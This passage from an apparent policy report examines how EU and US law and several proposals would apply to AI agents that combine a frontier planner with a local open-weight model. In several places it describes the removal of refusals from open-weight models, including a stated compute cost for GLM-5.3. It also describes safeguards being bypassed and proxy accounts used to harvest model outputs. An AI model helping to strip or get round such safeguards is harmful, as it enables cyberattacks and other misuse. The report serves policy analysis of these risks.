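| Download website | None as a model provider | None |
| Frontier provider | All the duties for advanced models | Safety plans and incident reports |
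| Operator | Depends on the use | None |

### The EU rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set a rough test for these models based on the computing used in training. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as 10²³ operations, which is typical of a model with a billion parameters. Nearly every model that can run an agent has more parameters than that.

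The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A Chinese company that uploads weights to a public website for download in the EU counts as a provider. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

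The EU exempts developers of open models from having to provide documentation, give information to businesses and appoint a representative, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models in the United States, found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Under the EU guidelines, a model with such a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption. A developer can check downloaders' identities for safety reasons or forbid specific dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

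#### Models with systemic risk

No exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, although protecting it from theft does little once anyone can download the weights.

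A provider can contest the label by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. However, the standard rises as the best models improve. Z.ai could therefore argue that GLM-5.3 doesn't meet the standard because it is about four months behind the best American models, even though it builds exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview.

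#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Removing refusals takes far less. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the cut-off is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations every second, roughly an H200's top speed for this kind of work, the total would be

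2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹,

or about one four-hundredth of the cut-off. The hobbyist in the example would therefore probably have no duties as a provider, despite making the model much more dangerous.

The Commission set a high threshold to spare the many developers who adapt models for harmless purposes. But it calls the computing test indicative, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. A regulator could still argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk enough to count, regardless of how much computing it takes, and a court would have to decide.

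The guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the download website, though the website may have duties under other EU laws. A business that sells an agent can also unexpectedly become a model provider. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution terms, the provider's duties pass to whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market.

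#### Enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and appoint outside experts to test it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market without waiting for formal proceedings to begin.

Such an order would work well against a hosted planner, because the provider can cut off its European customers. It would work against an open-weight model only before the weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launching the model, but a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings. An emergency order would therefore be the only realistic way to stop a similar release.

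#### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, has been in force since July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed operators' duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. An agent that only repairs code would usually fall outside those duties anyway. The Omnibus also softened the rule on staff training, which now requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

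Another amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive oversight of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The French company's agent combines models from two unrelated developers, so national authorities would probably oversee the agent while the AI Office oversaw the two model providers. An inquiry into one break-in could then involve several regulators, each with part of the evidence.

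The Omnibus also added a ban that directly addresses missing and bypassed safeguards, but only for sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from selling systems that are intended to make such material, or that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers must account for people who bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes, and regulators consider open-source release when judging what the provider should have done.

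The same ban covers deployers, the Act's term for those who use AI systems professionally, if they use a system to make this material, even if they bypassed the safeguards themselves. The ban suits a two-tier agent because it applies to the user wherever the models came from. But it doesn't cover hacking or weapons, and a developer could argue that altering a model's weights is a significant technical change the developer didn't have to anticipate.

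### US law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing them. New York has a similar law.

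These laws clearly cover the large American companies that provide planners, but they don't cover the download website or the operator. A Chinese developer might meet the threshold, but California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

Congress has passed no matching federal law, and in 2025 President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. American companies can legally use Chinese models, as CDO Magazine notes, although several government agencies restrict the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, October 2026) describes a federal approach based on purchasing limits, technical defences and support for American competitors.

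Federal law could change in 2027. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need the president's signature.

### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a detailed outline for legislation on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to manage the risks. The outline has five parts:

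1. Developers would assess the risks of their frontier models, including those they use only internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A waiting period would limit how quickly a new model could help build its successor.
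5. A qualified agency would block models that reached dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

The plan would apply directly to a planner from an American company, and could also apply to an American open-weight model before release. The fifth part might be especially strict for such models, because a developer can't easily show that safeguards are adequate when users can remove them. A model might therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

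The French company could avoid those limits by choosing a Chinese local model. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips, and he wants other countries to adopt similar principles. Without such agreements, strict rules for American open-weight models could increase the use of Chinese ones. The plan also would not cover the hobbyist or the operator, because its five parts concern developers of frontier models.

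*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. In their own essay, published the same day, OpenAI's leaders supported shared limits on AI capabilities but, as Parekh notes, proposed no role for government in enforcing them.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, were worried instead about dependence on China. They investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

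IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the House report it reviewed.

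The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue models are even harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. But they accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product.

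A bill of materials suits two-tier agents because it could name both models and record any alterations. It would help a customer who buys an agent, but not the victim of someone who builds one at home. The contract ban would mainly affect operators who work for the government. American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because a hobbyist can remove the refusals from those models too.

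China may itself limit the supply of open-weight models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to its leading models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, also expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. Operators could keep using the copies they already have, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

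### What other measures would reach

Most other proposals also reach only part of a two-tier agent.

| Measure | Local model | Planner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | If the developer is within the law's reach | Yes | No |
| Staged release | If the developer is within the law's reach | Already hosted | No |
| Rules for download websites | New downloads from those sites | No | No |
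| Identity checks | No | Yes | Only as the planner's customer |
| Operator liability | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes, if victims can find them |
| Incident reporting | If the operator reports | What the provider can see | If the duty covers operators |

#### Testing and staged release

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their security risks. Testing can show which models to restrict. A government can test a foreign model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it can't make a foreign developer postpone the release.

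A staged-release rule would require developers to offer a hosted version before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A long mandatory delay would hurt them more, because the weights would be less competitive by the time they were published.

#### Download websites and identity checks

A law could require download websites to label altered models, check whether uploaded models have had their refusals removed, or verify the identity of people who download the most capable models. These measures would mainly deter casual users, since people can share the files elsewhere. They would also burden researchers who need unrestricted models for safety tests. The EU guidelines already allow identity checks for security reasons, provided they don't unfairly discriminate by nationality or on other grounds.

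Identity checks are more practical for hosted models because a provider can close the account later. But the House chairs report that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Checks that miss large commercial operations would probably also miss some criminals who need only an occasional plan.

#### Liability and incident reporting

Holding operators liable would give them a reason to isolate their agents and keep good logs. It also fits the view of safety in Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), which compares AI to a hammer and argues for more emphasis on responsible use than on making the tool safe. Although Ng doesn't propose a liability law, a legal system that puts less responsibility on developers would have to put more on users.

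The French company would be easy to sue, unlike an anonymous attacker. The company might blame the harm on a bad plan from the frontier model, and that model's provider might reply that the local model carried out a good plan badly. A court would need both the provider's records and the operator's logs to determine the cause. Shared liability could give both sides a reason to keep those records, though customers would lose some privacy.

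Divided evidence also makes incident reporting difficult, since only the operator may have the full log. Requiring businesses that run agents to report incidents would partly solve this, though criminals are unlikely to report themselves. Amodei also welcomes the incident hotline that the White House is setting up with China, which could help when the two models come from different countries.

### The case against restricting open weights

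After the July breach of Hugging Face, the company analysed the attack with an open model because closed ones had refused. Ng argues that the incident reversed the usual story that open models are dangerous and closed ones are safe. He also believes that openness makes the technology safer over time because outsiders can examine the models.

Open models also give customers an alternative to relying on a few large companies. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledges that Chinese models can offer American businesses lower costs and more customisation. If restrictions removed Chinese models before comparable American ones existed, many businesses would pay more and have less control over their data, with small firms affected most.

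Restrictions also can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A ban on GLM-5.3 would stop a law-abiding security team from using it, while attackers kept their copies. This is a strong argument against banning models that are already released but a weaker one against testing new ones, since each new release can give attackers abilities they don't yet have.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, proposes nearly the opposite of restriction: a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold believes this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would invest less in models they had to give away. But the operator of a two-tier agent could then run the planner, as well as the local model, on their own hardware, and the planner's provider could no longer refuse a request or close an account.

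Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that an attack does less damage whichever model the attacker uses. For example, companies can install security fixes sooner, and banks can delay unusual payments. Unlike nearly every other proposal, these measures work against a two-tier agent even if nobody identifies its models or finds its operator.

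The need for resilience is already visible in South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The House committee cites public reports that they used a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American contract rules would not have stopped the attack, but better defences at the banks might have. However, resilience is expensive, and a small hospital can't improve its systems as quickly as a new model can spread. Resilience may also help less against biological weapons, where a single successful attack could cause enormous harm. These limits favour combining resilience with some control over the most dangerous releases.

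### Who would profit

Rules that make open weights harder to release would help Anthropic and OpenAI by weakening cheap competitors. Ng accuses some AI companies of stoking fear for this reason. Amodei's plan would also subject Anthropic itself to outside evaluators and possible limits on training, so commercial advantage is unlikely to be the only motive.

Ng and other supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on open models and China. Parekh points out that a cap on computing would directly reduce demand for those chips, while the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers would not. Chinese developers can also profit from free weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the model and selling the products and services around it.
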